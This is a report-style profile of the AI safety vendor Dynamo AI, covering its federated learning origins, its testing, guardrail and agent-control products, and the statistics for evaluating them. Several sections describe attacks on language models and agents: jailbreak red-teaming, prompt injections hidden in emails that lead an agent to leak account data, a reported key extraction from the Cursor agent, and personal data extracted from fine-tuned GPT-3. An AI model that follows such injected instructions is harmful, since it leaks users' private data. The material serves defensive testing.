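# Dynamo AI (formerly DynamoFL): testing, guardrails and compliance products for enterprise AI

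## How a federated learning company came to sell guardrails

Dynamo AI is a San Francisco company that sells software that tests AI systems, blocks forbidden inputs and outputs while those systems run, and records both so that auditors can check them. Its customers are mainly banks, insurers and other regulated firms. Vaikkunth Mugunthan and Christian Lau founded it as DynamoFL in 2021, when they were doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "FL" stood for federated learning, a way for several data holders to train one shared model while each keeps its own data. The company dropped "FL" from its trading name in 2024, and by 2026 it no longer listed federated learning among its products.

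Most of what the company now sells concerns language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and can therefore answer questions or summarize documents. Suppose a bank lets a model answer customers' questions about loans. The model may produce a hallucination, a statement that is false or unsupported by the material it was given, such as a fee the bank does not charge. A customer may try a jailbreak, an input written to make the model produce output it is not allowed to give. An outsider may carry out a prompt injection by hiding instructions in a document that the model reads and follows. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking the system, before or after release, to find how it fails. A guardrail is a separate check on a model's inputs or outputs that can block, alter or log them.

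All of this matters more with agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as databases or email as well as producing text. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) mentions agents that book flights, execute trades and manage infrastructure.

### Origins at MIT

Mugunthan began his graduate work on the theory of privacy under Lalana Kagal, a principal research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). A poster session there led to a summer internship at JPMorgan, where he came across federated learning and found that financial firms wanted it. According to MIT CSAIL's *DynamoFL*, a December 2022 profile, the company started as the last chapter of his thesis. He published a paper on a simulator for private federated learning, hired a contractor to build a simple prototype, and then brought in Lau, an MIT colleague, as co-founder.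 Several companies tried to hire him to build their own federated learning systems, which he took as a sign that large firms would trust him. This account is Mugunthan's own, published by CSAIL, and the company belongs to the laboratory's start-up programme.

Neither founder had finished their doctorate when they started the company; MIT News dates both degrees to 2022. The company went through Y Combinator, which funds and coaches young companies, and Y Combinator's directory lists it in the winter 2022 batch.

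### How federated learning works

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions come close to the actual outcomes. Developers usually gather all the data in one place first. A bank with customers in several countries may not be allowed to do this because privacy laws restrict sending records abroad, and rival banks are unlikely to want to combine their data.

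Federated learning moves the model instead of the data. A central server sends the same starting model to every participant. Each participant trains its copy on its own machines, using its own records, and sends back the new parameters or the changes to them. The server combines these into one model and sends it out again. This cycle repeats dozens or even hundreds of times (Zewe, 2022, *Collaborative machine learning that preserves privacy*, MIT News).

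The combining step is an average. The usual rule weights each participant by its number of records:

new value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

where n is a participant's number of records and w the value it arrived at. Take a model with a single parameter and two banks. The first has 3,000 records and ends its local training at 0.2; the second has 1,000 records and ends at 0.6. The server computes (3,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 4,000 = 0.3. An unweighted average would give 0.4 and let the small bank pull as hard as the large one. It makes no difference whether the banks send values or changes. If both started from 0.1, the changes are 0.1 and 0.5, their weighted average is 0.2, and the new value is again 0.3. Real models repeat this sum for millions or billions of parameters.

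### Why updates leak, and what differential privacy adds

The records stay at the bank, but the update is calculated from them, so someone who sees the update can sometimes recover the records. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. Suppose a bank trains one for a single step on one customer, who has an income of 4 and debts of 2 in some unit. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the matching input, and the constant in proportion to the error alone. If the server receives changes of 1.2 and 0.6 for the weights and 0.3 for the constant, it can divide the first two by the third to get 4 and 2, the customer's record. Larger batches and deeper models make this harder but not impossible.

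University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* describes reconstruction of this kind and two other attacks. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is already a breach if the data come from, say, a cancer clinic. Extraction works on the shared model, a copy of which every participant receives. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Protecting trained models in privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024), warned that trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text. Because others can learn about data that never leave their owner, MIT CSAIL went too far in 2022 when it wrote that companies could use DynamoFL to share a model across borders "with guaranteed legal compliance".

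Differential privacy addresses the second issue by limiting how much one person's record can change a computation's output. If a model is trained once with a customer's record and once without it, the probability of any given result in one case can be at most e^ε times its probability in the other, where the developer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so a result that has a 10% chance without the record has a chance of between roughly 9% and 11% with it, and someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about that customer. A larger ε allows a larger gap and protects less. Versions for neural networks usually add a second small number, δ, which loosens the bound slightly. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit calls differential privacy the strongest known protection for information that a trained model could reveal.

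In practice, the guarantee comes from clipping and noise. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy in FLARE*, part of the manual for a federated learning toolkit, describes a version in which each participant calculates the change each record would make to the model. The participant caps the size of that change so that no customer can affect the model much, then adds random noise, scaled to the cap, to hide each record's effect. Participants can also filter the finished update just before they send it.

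The noise reduces accuracy, especially when partners have different privacy needs. Traditional methods hold everyone to the strictest privacy level among them, which can significantly degrade the model, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research boosts privacy, security*. The laboratory's researchers propose grouping participants by their privacy needs instead. SiliconANGLE's *DynamoFL raises $15.1M to tackle language model data leaks* (2023) gave a more favorable account, describing differential privacy as noise in the training records that protects privacy without compromising development. The training method above instead adds noise to the model's updates, leaves the records unchanged, and reduces accuracy.

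### The FedLTN research

Mugunthan and Kagal's best-documented research from these years dealt with other weaknesses of federated learning. Sending a large model back and forth uses a lot of bandwidth, differences between participants' data hurt the combined model, and an averaged model is not tailored to any one participant. Their method, FedLTN, was due to be presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. It relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that can do equally well. To find the smaller network (the "winning ticket"), FedLTN removes parts of the large one, checks that accuracy is still above a set threshold, and removes more.

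FedLTN changed this routine in several ways. It did not reset the surviving parameters to their original values after each round of pruning, as earlier methods had. It also trained the model before pruning began, so that it could prune faster. It left unpruned the layers that held statistical information about a participant's own data, which gave each participant a more personal model, and it let participants on slow networks start from a model that others had already pruned. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists FedLTN after two earlier related systems, LotteryFL and CELL, and attributes its faster and greater pruning to skipping the reset.

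Zewe reported that in one simulation, ordinary federated learning produced a 45-megabyte model, while FedLTN produced a 5-megabyte model with the same accuracy. In another, a leading method needed 12,000 megabytes of traffic to train one model and FedLTN needed 4,500. The proportional savings in size and traffic need not match, because the tests were separate and a model that shrinks in stages is still large in the early rounds. FedLTN's overall accuracy beat the best personalization method by nearly 10%. These results all came from simulations on labelled data and provide no evidence about leakage. Mugunthan was working at the time to build FedLTN into DynamoFL's software. FedLTN is now of historical interest, as evidence of what the founders were good at.

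### Money

Investors first backed DynamoFL as a federated learning company. Samsung Next's *Why we invested in DynamoFL, a federated learning platform for AI* praised its combination of personalization and performance, claimed that no competitor offered personalization on such a platform, and said Nexus Venture Partners led the $4.1 million seed round. The company says the round was $4.2 million, and Entrepreneur dates it to 2022. The only valuation on record is $35 million. MIT CSAIL reported it without naming a source and dated it to before Mugunthan finished his doctorate.

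The larger round, a Series A of $15.1 million, followed on 16 August 2023. Canapi Ventures and Nexus led it, and Formus Capital and Soma Capital joined (DynamoFL, 2023). Some individuals in related jobs also invested: Vojtech Jina, who led privacy-preserving machine learning at Apple; Tolga Erbay, who ran governance, risk and compliance at Dropbox; and Charu Jangid, a product leader at Snowflake, a data company. Canapi invests in financial technology and introduces its companies to a network of banks, which may have been as valuable as the money. The announcement gave no valuation but put the total raised at $19.3 million. A CSAIL profile a year later put it at $19.4 million, a difference that may be due to rounding.

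### The change of direction

By the time of its Series A, DynamoFL had already begun to expand beyond federated learning, which it had pitched in 2022 for any industry, including self-driving cars. In August 2023 it was offering to train language models safely on a firm's internal data. It sold federated learning, differential privacy and a "Privacy Evaluation Suite" that tested models for leaks as separate modules. Its researchers had recently extracted personal details from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to show the need for such tests. *Dynamo AI*, MIT CSAIL's July 2024 profile, dates the pivot to late 2023 and early 2024, which was the end of this shift.

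DynamoFL renamed itself Dynamo AI on 16 April 2024. Mugunthan (2024), in *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI*, gave two reasons. The first was that customers who used federated learning to comply with laws on exporting data had to show that nobody could extract the data from the resulting models. That meant attacking the models and documenting the results for regulators, so the company had to supply testing along with training. The second was that generative AI brought leaks of personal data and "systematic misuse", much of which happens after training, when people use the system.

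The first reason is easy to believe, because a record can easily be recovered from a careless model update. The second probably mattered more to sales, since only firms that train models need a tool for private training, while firms that rent a finished model still have to control its inputs and outputs. Mugunthan did not make this argument, and without sales figures by product it is a guess. Lau made a related argument to a House subcommittee in September 2025. According to the company's summary (Dynamo AI, 2025), he said that for nearly every successful AI project, another fails to reach production because institutions struggle to manage the risk. The summary gives no figures to support this, and the company sells risk controls.

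The product list changed again after the renaming. The table compares the suite Mugunthan described in April 2024 with the one in Dynamo AI's 2026 documentation, *Getting Started with DynamoAI*.

| Product | April 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DynamoEval | More than 20 privacy, security and hallucination tests, with documentation | Automated stress tests, with documentation for audits |
| DynamoEnhance | Federated learning, differential privacy, removal of personal data, other repairs | Not listed |
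| DynamoGuard | Guardrails and monitoring | Guardrails and monitoring |
| AgentWarden | Not yet on sale | Controls on what agents can do |

Federated learning had become part of DynamoEnhance. Mugunthan promised in 2024 that the company would "continue to boost its investment" in it, and Dynamo AI's *Unlocking Differential Privacy for LLMs* outlined a plan to add differentially private training for models too large for a single processor. The name later disappeared from the sales material. In September 2025, the reseller Carahsoft's page *Dynamo AI Solutions for the Public Sector* listed only DynamoEval and DynamoGuard, as did Dynamo AI's home page in June 2026. Research internships that Y Combinator advertised in mid-2026 were for DynamoGuard, DynamoEval and AgentWarden. In November 2026, Dynamo AI's page for banks and insurers mentioned neither federated learning nor differential privacy.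 One of DynamoEnhance's functions seems to survive in the guardrails described on that page, which can redact sensitive data.

Dynamo AI does not appear to have announced DynamoEnhance's withdrawal, and it may still run federated learning for older customers. Its 2026 documentation does not indicate that the company ever offered it. The old name remains in legal use, and the witness form that Lau gave the House Financial Services Committee (2025) lists his employer as "DynamoFL Inc."

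### The company in 2026

Dynamo AI has since added government and defence as a second market. In December 2025 it announced a US Army small-business research contract for tools that automate AI risk management (Dynamo AI, 2025).

News searches up to early December 2026 turn up no funding round after the Series A, no sale of the company and no change of leadership, and Y Combinator still listed both founders as active in June 2026. Several similar firms found buyers that year, so a bank choosing a small independent supplier has to allow for a change of ownership. In August, SecurityInfoWatch reported that Anaconda, which makes software for AI developers, had bought Enkrypt AI (*Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). The legal AI company Harvey took over Guardrails AI in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*).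 In November, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

Dynamo AI is small. In August 2023 it reportedly planned to hire 18 people by the end of the year. MIT CSAIL counted 45 employees in July 2024, and Y Combinator's *Jobs at Dynamo AI* listed a team of 40 in June 2026. Such directory entries can be out of date, so the two counts are weak evidence that the company shrank, but they suggest that it moved into guardrails and agents without much growth in staff.

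## Testing an AI system before release

A bank preparing to release a customer assistant would start with DynamoEval, Dynamo AI's testing product, which attacks the assistant and records how it fails. The tests worth running depend on how the bank built the assistant. It may have rented a finished model and given it instructions and documents. It may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the bank's own material, such as transcripts of customer calls. A fine-tuned model can memorize customers' details from that material. A bank that never trained a model on its records can skip most of the leakage tests below, but it still has to check what the assistant reveals from the files it reads while running.

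### Data leakage

To run the leakage tests, the bank gives DynamoEval the model and its fine-tuning data. The software needs this data to tell real leaks from made-up output.

In a membership inference test, the software simulates an attack by scoring each record on a list and treating those above a cut-off as members of the training set. One summary of the result is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In a walk-through of the product, Dynamo AI got 0.77 and called this a significant vulnerability.

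The AUC averages over all cut-offs, but an attacker needs only one that works well. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 names and the model was trained on 100 of them. A loose cut-off that catches 40% of members and wrongly flags 10% of the others yields 40 correct names and 990 wrong ones, which is nearly useless. A strict cut-off that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others yields 10 correct names and about one wrong one. The attacker finds fewer people this way but can be much more confident about each. DynamoEval therefore also reports the share of members caught at several low false positive rates, and these figures are a good place for a bank to start.

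The test also needs a fair comparison group. If the training transcripts date from 2024 and the comparison transcripts from 2026, the software can separate them by the products customers mention, and a high AUC is then not evidence of memorization. The Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing* describes research that proposes random splits as one solution. A bank that does its own fine-tuning can easily do this by holding back a random tenth of the records before it begins.

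A more direct test is to try to extract personal data from the model. The software prompts the model many times, searches the output for personal details such as names and email addresses, and compares them with the training data. Recall is the share of personal details in the training data that the software recovered, and precision is the share of details in the output that came from the training data.

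Dynamo AI's *Evaluation Tests*, part of its software manual, includes a sample result that shows why the totals should be broken down by type of detail. The training data held 4,912 details and the model produced 2,945, of which 69 matched, giving a recall of 1.4% and a precision of 2.3%. But 57 of the matches were dates, which can easily match by chance. Only six were people's names, out of 922 in the data, and none of the 424 email addresses the model produced matched.

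Training-text extraction tests check whether a model reproduces whole passages from its training data. The software supplies the opening words of a document and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original, for example by counting overlapping words. Sun (2024), in *Testing LLMs for Data Leakage Vulnerabilities with DynamoEval*, gave the language model Llama 2 13B the first 22 words of a paragraph from a Harry Potter novel, and it produced 40 words that matched the book. A famous novel probably appears many times in a model's training data, so this result is weak evidence that a model would reproduce a customer letter that appears once. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* accounts for this difference by classifying extracted text according to how often it occurred in the training data. Text that a model memorized after a single appearance indicates a severe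 risk.

Dynamo AI proposes several remedies. During fine-tuning, a bank can use differential privacy, remove personal details and duplicate records, or choose a smaller model, since smaller models memorize less. Once the assistant is running, a guardrail can redact personal data from its answers. The company reports that differential privacy significantly reduced the AUC in its walk-through, but gives no figure. It warned early on that redaction tools miss personal details, that the remaining data can still identify people, and that heavy redaction makes the model less useful (Saxena, 2023, *FTC Evaluates OpenAI*).

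The guardrail is the weakest of these remedies, because the model still holds the data and anyone who gets a copy of the model can bypass the guardrail. DynamoEnhance is no longer on the product list, so the guardrail is the one remedy that Dynamo AI clearly still sells. A bank that fails a leakage test may therefore need another supplier to fix the cause.

### The GPT-3 demonstration

On 18 July 2023, Saxena announced that the company's researchers had used such tests to extract 257 personal details from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, including the names of executives and "private contract values". Five days earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission had announced an investigation of OpenAI, partly over how it protected personal information.

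*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023), which both founders co-authored, gives the full account. The researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune Curie, a GPT-3 model, to sort emails into seven folders. The training emails came from the energy company Enron and had been made public years earlier by a US regulator. The researchers then queried the fine-tuned model 1,800 times, half with random text from the web and half with a blank prompt. To remove names that GPT-3 would have produced anyway, they queried the original model equally often and discarded whatever it also produced.

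The remaining details were less dramatic than the announcement suggests. Of the 257 details, 92 were names of organizations, including KPMG and C-SPAN, and 51 were names of people, including Enron's former chief executive. Another 28 were dollar amounts, such as "8.5 million" and "29.95", which the paper does not connect to any contract. Recall was 4.06% and precision 2.45%, so only about one in 40 of the details the model produced came from the emails, and an outsider without the emails could not have told which. DynamoFL nevertheless said in its August 2023 funding announcement that such details "could be easily extracted".

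In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Curie on 149 emails to write the body of a message from its subject line. With 745 queries based on subject lines from the training set, they recovered 236 details, or 27.83% of those in the emails. With 1,275 queries based on subject lines the model had never seen, they recovered 223, or 26.29%. This is more worrying for a bank than the first experiment, because an employee drafting an unrelated email could come across someone else's details without attacking the model. The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but only the version in its table is consistent, with both figures implying a total of about 848 details. The researchers did not compare the results with the original model this time, and more than a quarter of the matches were dates, so some may be coincidence.

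Curie is long obsolete, and these percentages don't measure how much a current model would leak. But the work does show that fine-tuning on a small set of emails could be enough to expose some of their contents.

### Testing against a policy

The bank also has to know whether its assistant obeys the bank's rules, such as a ban on giving investment advice. Dynamo AI's *Scaling Redteaming of AI Guardrails* (2025) estimates that testing one application against one policy by hand takes four to ten weeks, and says that firms often have ten or more policies per application. The company bases this estimate on its work with large customers but gives no supporting data. It says software can cut the time to write test examples from weeks to hours. The bank's lawyers and product managers still have to agree on what counts as investment advice, which accounts for one to two weeks of the estimate.

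After the bank chooses its policies, the test divides each one into attack areas, ten in the set-up followed here. For investment advice, these might include pensions, individual shares and cryptocurrency. For each area, the software writes base prompts, which are plain requests that the assistant should refuse or redirect. It then turns each base prompt into several attacks. Light attacks change little more than the wording or spelling and could come from an ordinary customer. Expert attacks draw on published jailbreak research, and some continue over a whole conversation, adapting each message to the assistant's last reply.

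The software sends all of these to the assistant with its defences switched on, because customers will meet the whole system and not the bare model. A grader, usually another model, then decides whether each response violates the policy. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a violation:

attack success rate = violating responses / attempts

Suppose a policy has 10 areas with 5 base prompts in each, and each prompt is tried with 7 types of attack, for a total of 10 × 5 × 7 = 350 attempts. If 28 succeed, the success rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6% to 11.3%. If 20 of those 28 successes came from one type of attack, that type succeeded in 20 of its 50 attempts, or 40%, while the other six together succeeded in 8 of 300, or 2.7%. The bank would then have one serious weakness to fix, which the overall rate of 8% doesn't show.

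A perfect score would also leave room for doubt. A system with a true failure rate of 0.86% would still have no failures in 350 attempts about one time in 20. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a better than even chance of causing at least one failure.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 350 attempts were independent. The attempts come from only 50 base prompts, and if the assistant mishandles one version of a prompt, it will probably mishandle others. If the results for the seven versions of a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the test provides as much information as 350 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or about 88, independent attempts. The interval around 8% widens to roughly 4% to 16%. Adding base prompts would narrow it more than adding variations of the existing ones.

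The grader also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, it will report about seven successful attacks on a system that never failed. Dynamo AI recommends human review and lets users correct the grades. Reviewers need to check a random sample of the passes as well as the reported failures, because any violation the grader missed will be among the passes.

Resisting known attacks is also weak evidence that a system will resist new ones. Dynamo AI says its researchers keep adding techniques, and that its jailbreak tests cover more than 20. The manual for Strands Agents, a toolkit with similar tests, warns that a run in which no attack succeeds is "evidence, not proof". It advises developers to keep every successful attack and repeat it after each change to the system. This catches old faults that return, but a team can end up fixing little beyond the system's responses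 to those exact prompts, so some test prompts should stay hidden from the people making the fixes.

If the user supplies no dataset for a policy jailbreak test, the test uses 50 prompts from a public list of harmful requests. *Evaluation Tests* describes these as a small set for testing purposes. A bank that kept this default would learn very little about how its AI system handles investment advice.

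Dynamo AI sells both the test and the guardrails being tested. Its policy compliance test measures the assistant before and after the bank adds DynamoGuard's guardrails, and the company presents the difference as a reduction in risk. The test uses DynamoGuard policies and their example data, so a guardrail built from the same policy description is likely to do well on the test even where that description is incomplete. The comparison is still useful for finding faults, but a bank that wants to know how much protection it is buying should add prompts written by its own staff or an outside tester, and have people who did not build the guardrail grade the answers.

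### Hallucinations and reports

DynamoEval also tests for hallucinations. Dynamo AI's *Security and Compliance Evaluations for Enterprise Generative and Agentic AI Systems* describes tests that classify hallucinations by type and look for their causes, using definitions the customer can adapt. The type matters as much as the number of hallucinations because different types need different repairs. The bank's assistant, for example, would need one repair if it invented a fee and another if it took a correct fee from the wrong document.

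Every test produces a PDF report. In the privacy walk-through, the report covered the attack method, the results and suggested improvements. Users can adjust the grades before approving them, so the bank should keep the original prompts, responses and grades along with the final report.

### When the system is an agent

An assistant that can send email or change an account may do harm before anyone reads its reply, so testing it requires more than grading its answers. In April 2025 Dynamo AI was offering to test agents with simulated attacks, including prompt injections hidden in material that the agent reads. Lin (2025) announced the first capability of AgentWarden on 7 November in *Introducing the First of Dynamo AgentWarden's Capabilities for Agentic AI Security*. AgentWarden starts from the agent's tools, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of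 linking agents to other software.

AgentWarden labels each tool according to whether it can bring in untrusted content, read private data or send information outside. An agent with all three abilities can leak data even if every tool works as intended. For example, a customer's email could contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to look up another person's account and send the details out. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check*, the manual of another agent tool, credits the software developer Simon Willison with calling this combination the "lethal trifecta". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises against giving any single component all three abilities. Lin reports that in September 2025 Dynamo AI's team used this pattern to get secret keys out of the coding agent Cursor through GitHub's MCP server. The attack took less than two hours and came after both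 companies had said they had fixed the problem.

Dynamo AI's *Static Evaluation* adds a second dangerous combination: exposure to untrusted content and the power to change something, especially irreversibly. This may be the worse of the two for a bank, since an agent that reads customers' emails and can move money can cause a loss without leaking anything. The evaluation distinguishes what the agent could do with its tools from what it did in recorded sessions. The records show which risks are already part of normal use and which dangerous tools nobody needs.

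Removing those tools is the easiest fix. An agent with 20 tools that read outside content, 10 that read private data and 5 that send information out has 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 possible routes for a leak. Removing four of the sending tools leaves 200 routes, and removing the fifth leaves none. On its product page, Dynamo AI describes a coding agent with 154 tools and over a million routes, and says AgentWarden eliminated 97% of the "attack surface". If that means routes, at least 30,000 remained, and an attacker needs only one. The page gives no figures for how many attacks AgentWarden stopped or how much legitimate work it blocked.

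The main addition since the launch is enforcement, which Lin had promised for later and the 2026 documentation describes in detail. AgentWarden drafts controls from the evaluation, and bank staff review and edit them before they take effect. Dynamo AI's *How AgentWarden Works* lists four points at which the software then checks the agent: when a prompt arrives, before a tool acts, when the tool returns a result, and before the final answer reaches the user. Depending on the point, it can allow or block the step, ask a person to approve it, or replace the content. Lau argued for such controls at a House Homeland Security Committee roundtable in April 2026, saying that "AI security cannot stop at model safety", according to Dynamo AI (2026).

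AgentWarden's checks depend on the software around them. Dynamo AI's *Policy Workflow* notes that some systems do not expose every checkpoint, in which case AgentWarden warns that it cannot enforce the affected control. Even when it can check a step, AgentWarden only returns a decision, which the bank's own application has to carry out. Before release, the bank should therefore attempt a forbidden transfer in a test account and confirm both that AgentWarden logged a block and that no money moved.

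## Setting up and tuning a guardrail

If tests show that the bank's assistant sometimes breaks the ban on personal investment advice, the bank can rewrite the assistant's instructions, but it will still depend on one model to follow them. DynamoGuard adds small models that check the assistant's incoming and outgoing messages for violations of the bank's policies. According to Dynamo AI's *Overview*, it works with any model an application can reach through a programming interface, so the bank can use it with a rented model. The company also warns there that it "cannot guarantee 100% accurate detection of noncompliant events" and tells customers to tune their guardrails carefully.

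### Writing the policy

A policy consists of a description, a use case, and lists of allowed and disallowed behaviours. Dynamo AI's *How to Create Policy Guardrails* recommends listing five to ten of each, and uses a ban on financial advice as its example. Under such a ban, a bank might disallow recommending that a customer buy or sell a particular investment, or suggesting how to divide their savings. It might allow explaining what a bond is, or stating the fees on the bank's own funds. The guardrail needs the allowed list to learn what acceptable answers look like, and the most useful entries are only just acceptable. Under a ban on tax advice, for instance, the assistant could state when taxes are due but couldn't advise someone to file by a certain date.

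The bank also has to decide whether to check customers' questions or the assistant's replies. Dynamo AI recommends wording the two kinds of policy differently, because people phrase requests for advice differently from the advice itself. A guardrail on questions would stop "Should I move my savings into shares?" before it reached the assistant, even though the assistant might have properly referred the customer to an adviser. The bank forbids the assistant from giving advice, so it needs a guardrail on replies, which stops only advice the assistant actually gives.

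### Correcting the examples and training the model

DynamoGuard next generates borderline examples from the written policy, using a proprietary technique that Dynamo AI calls Automatic Policy Optimization. For a guardrail on replies, each example pairs a customer's message with a response. In one, the assistant might tell a customer that most people their age hold more shares than bonds. The employee who wrote the policy marks each example as compliant or noncompliant according to the policy as written, not what they meant to write. If they want to call this reply a violation but no disallowed behaviour covers it, the policy has a gap, which they should fix before going on.

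The software then produces about 1,000 training examples, some modelled on jailbreaks, and staff can relabel any of them. Dynamo AI advises reviewing as many as possible. Reviewing them all at 20 seconds each would take one person about five and a half hours. The company estimates that a typical guardrail takes about eight hours of a product or technology employee's time over four weeks, but only two hours from legal, risk and security experts combined. The lawyers will therefore see only some of the examples, and their time is best spent on the borderline ones.

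Finally, DynamoGuard uses the corrected examples to fine-tune a small model that sorts replies into compliant and noncompliant. The main reason to use a small model is cost. Fozdar (2025), in *Breaking the Bank on AI Guardrails*, estimates that a well-defined policy takes about 250 tokens, or pieces of words. A bank that put 12 policies into a large model's instructions would pay to process 3,000 extra tokens with every request. At Fozdar's price of $2.50 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 million requests would cost an extra $750,000. GPT-4o is now old, and the estimate leaves out the staff time that a trained guardrail needs, so small models make most sense where traffic is heavy and policies rarely change.

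### Choosing a threshold

The trained model scores each reply, and the guardrail flags as violations those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more compliant replies. Recall is the share of violations that the guardrail catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of compliant replies that it flags.

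As an illustration, suppose the assistant sends 100,000 replies a day and 500 of them give personal investment advice. The bank is considering two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Violations caught | 450 | 375 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 125 |
| Compliant replies wrongly flagged | 1,990 | about 498 |
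| Precision | 18% | 43% |

Precision is low in both cases because there are 199 compliant replies for every violation, so even a small error rate produces many wrong flags. The lower threshold catches 75 more violations than the higher one and wrongly flags about 1,490 more replies, or 20 for each extra violation caught. If a wrong flag only means that a customer sees a link to a human adviser, 20 of them may be acceptable to stop one piece of improper advice. But if an employee has to review every flag, at 30 seconds each, the lower threshold would create about 20 hours of work a day and the higher one about seven.

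Dynamo AI's *How to Evaluate Guardrails* recommends plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold before choosing one. It also warns that teams often put too much weight on recall, a habit from traditional cybersecurity, where extra checks rarely bother the user.

The bank can also treat flagged replies differently according to their scores. Content moderation systems, which Dynamo AI suggests as a model, often act automatically on clear cases and pass doubtful ones to people. The bank could block the 873 or so replies above the higher threshold. Another 1,570 replies fall between the two thresholds, and about one in 21 of these is a violation. A customer in a live chat can't wait for a human reviewer, so the bank might send these replies with a standard note that the assistant doesn't give investment advice.

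Staff measure these rates by running the guardrail on a benchmark, a set of messages with correct labels. Dynamo AI recommends at least 100 messages, which is far too few to choose between the two thresholds above. If 50 of them are compliant and the guardrail wrongly flags one, the estimated false positive rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. On the illustrative day, that means from 350 to more than 10,000 wrong flags. The bank would do better to run the guardrail on several thousand real replies from a pilot. Nearly all of these will be compliant, so staff can estimate the false positive rate well by reading only the flagged ones.

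### Adding more policies

The bank will have other policies too, and will probably block a reply if any one of them flags it. Suppose it has five, each with a false positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. A compliant reply then has a 90.4% chance (0.98⁵) of passing all five, so the system wrongly flags 9.6% of compliant replies. Dynamo AI warns that false positives "stack" in this way and advises setting a limit for the whole system as well as for each guardrail. To keep the total at 2%, each of the five would need a rate of about 0.4%.

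Independence is close to the worst case, because the combined false positive rate can never exceed 10%. If all five policies wrongly flagged the same replies, it would stay at 2%. Policies on related subjects probably overlap. Still, this is a reason to be careful with Dynamo AI's advice that several narrow guardrails can perform better than one broad one. The company mentions the added delay and computing cost, but each guardrail also brings its own false positives.

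### Connecting the guardrail

According to Dynamo AI's *Catch AI Misuse and Failures in Real Time*, a customer can either replace its model's address with DynamoGuard's, so that all traffic passes through the product, or have its application send single messages to DynamoGuard for analysis and act on the results itself. Routing all traffic takes less programming and makes it hard to leave a message unchecked, but a fault in DynamoGuard could then stop the whole assistant. Sending single messages gives the customer more control over what happens next, but messages go unchecked if a programmer forgets to send them. Routing all traffic is therefore safer for a rule that applies to every reply.

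The bank also chooses what the guardrail does when it finds a violation. Blocking suits investment advice, because software can't reliably remove the advice from a paragraph and leave the rest intact. Altering the text works better for account numbers, which the guardrail can redact. Logging alone is useful in the first few weeks, when staff want to see what the guardrail would block before it interrupts any customers.

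These choices may not take effect when DynamoGuard is connected to other software. Many firms send their model traffic through a gateway, a program that passes requests on to different models. One such gateway, LiteLLM, currently supports only blocking, according to its manual, *DynamoAI Guardrails*. If a DynamoGuard policy calls for a warning or a redaction, LiteLLM treats the check as passed and lets the text through. A bank that connected a policy for redacting account numbers this way would think it was redacting them when it wasn't. When LiteLLM does block a message, it returns a general server error, which the bank's application has to turn into a polite reply.

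LiteLLM can run the check before the model receives a message, while the model is processing it, or after the model has replied. The investment policy needs the check to run after the reply. Running the check while the model processes the message saves time, but it can't keep private data from an outside model provider because the message has already been sent.

A customer can run DynamoGuard in its private cloud or on its own servers, and both options let it keep its messages on systems it controls. Using its own servers gives it the most control, but it has to buy and maintain them. The software also runs on ordinary processors, which cost less than graphics processors but are slower.

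Since June 2025, Dynamo AI has also offered guardrails that run on an employee's own computer. *Introducing DynamoGuard On-Device Guardrails* (Fozdar, 2025) describes a hybrid version, which checks a prompt on the device before it reaches a cloud tool such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a local version, in which the AI model also runs on the device. Fozdar claims that the device can run more than 100 guardrails and that checks take less than 55 milliseconds. Intel's *Secure, Real-time AI Guardrails at the Device Level* (2026) gives limits of 40 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 135 on a neural processing unit, a chip designed for AI, so the delay depends on the hardware. Intel adds that it does not audit third-party data. On-device guardrails could stop employees from pasting customers' records into outside AI tools, but they would do little for the customer assistant, which runs on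 the bank's servers.

### Monitoring

Customers will write in ways that the training examples didn't cover, so staff have to keep checking samples of real traffic. They can find wrongly flagged replies by reviewing the flags, but missed violations are much harder to find. At the lower threshold in the example, 97,560 replies pass each day and 50 of them are violations, or about one in 1,950. A random sample of 1,000 of these replies has only a 40% chance of containing a violation.

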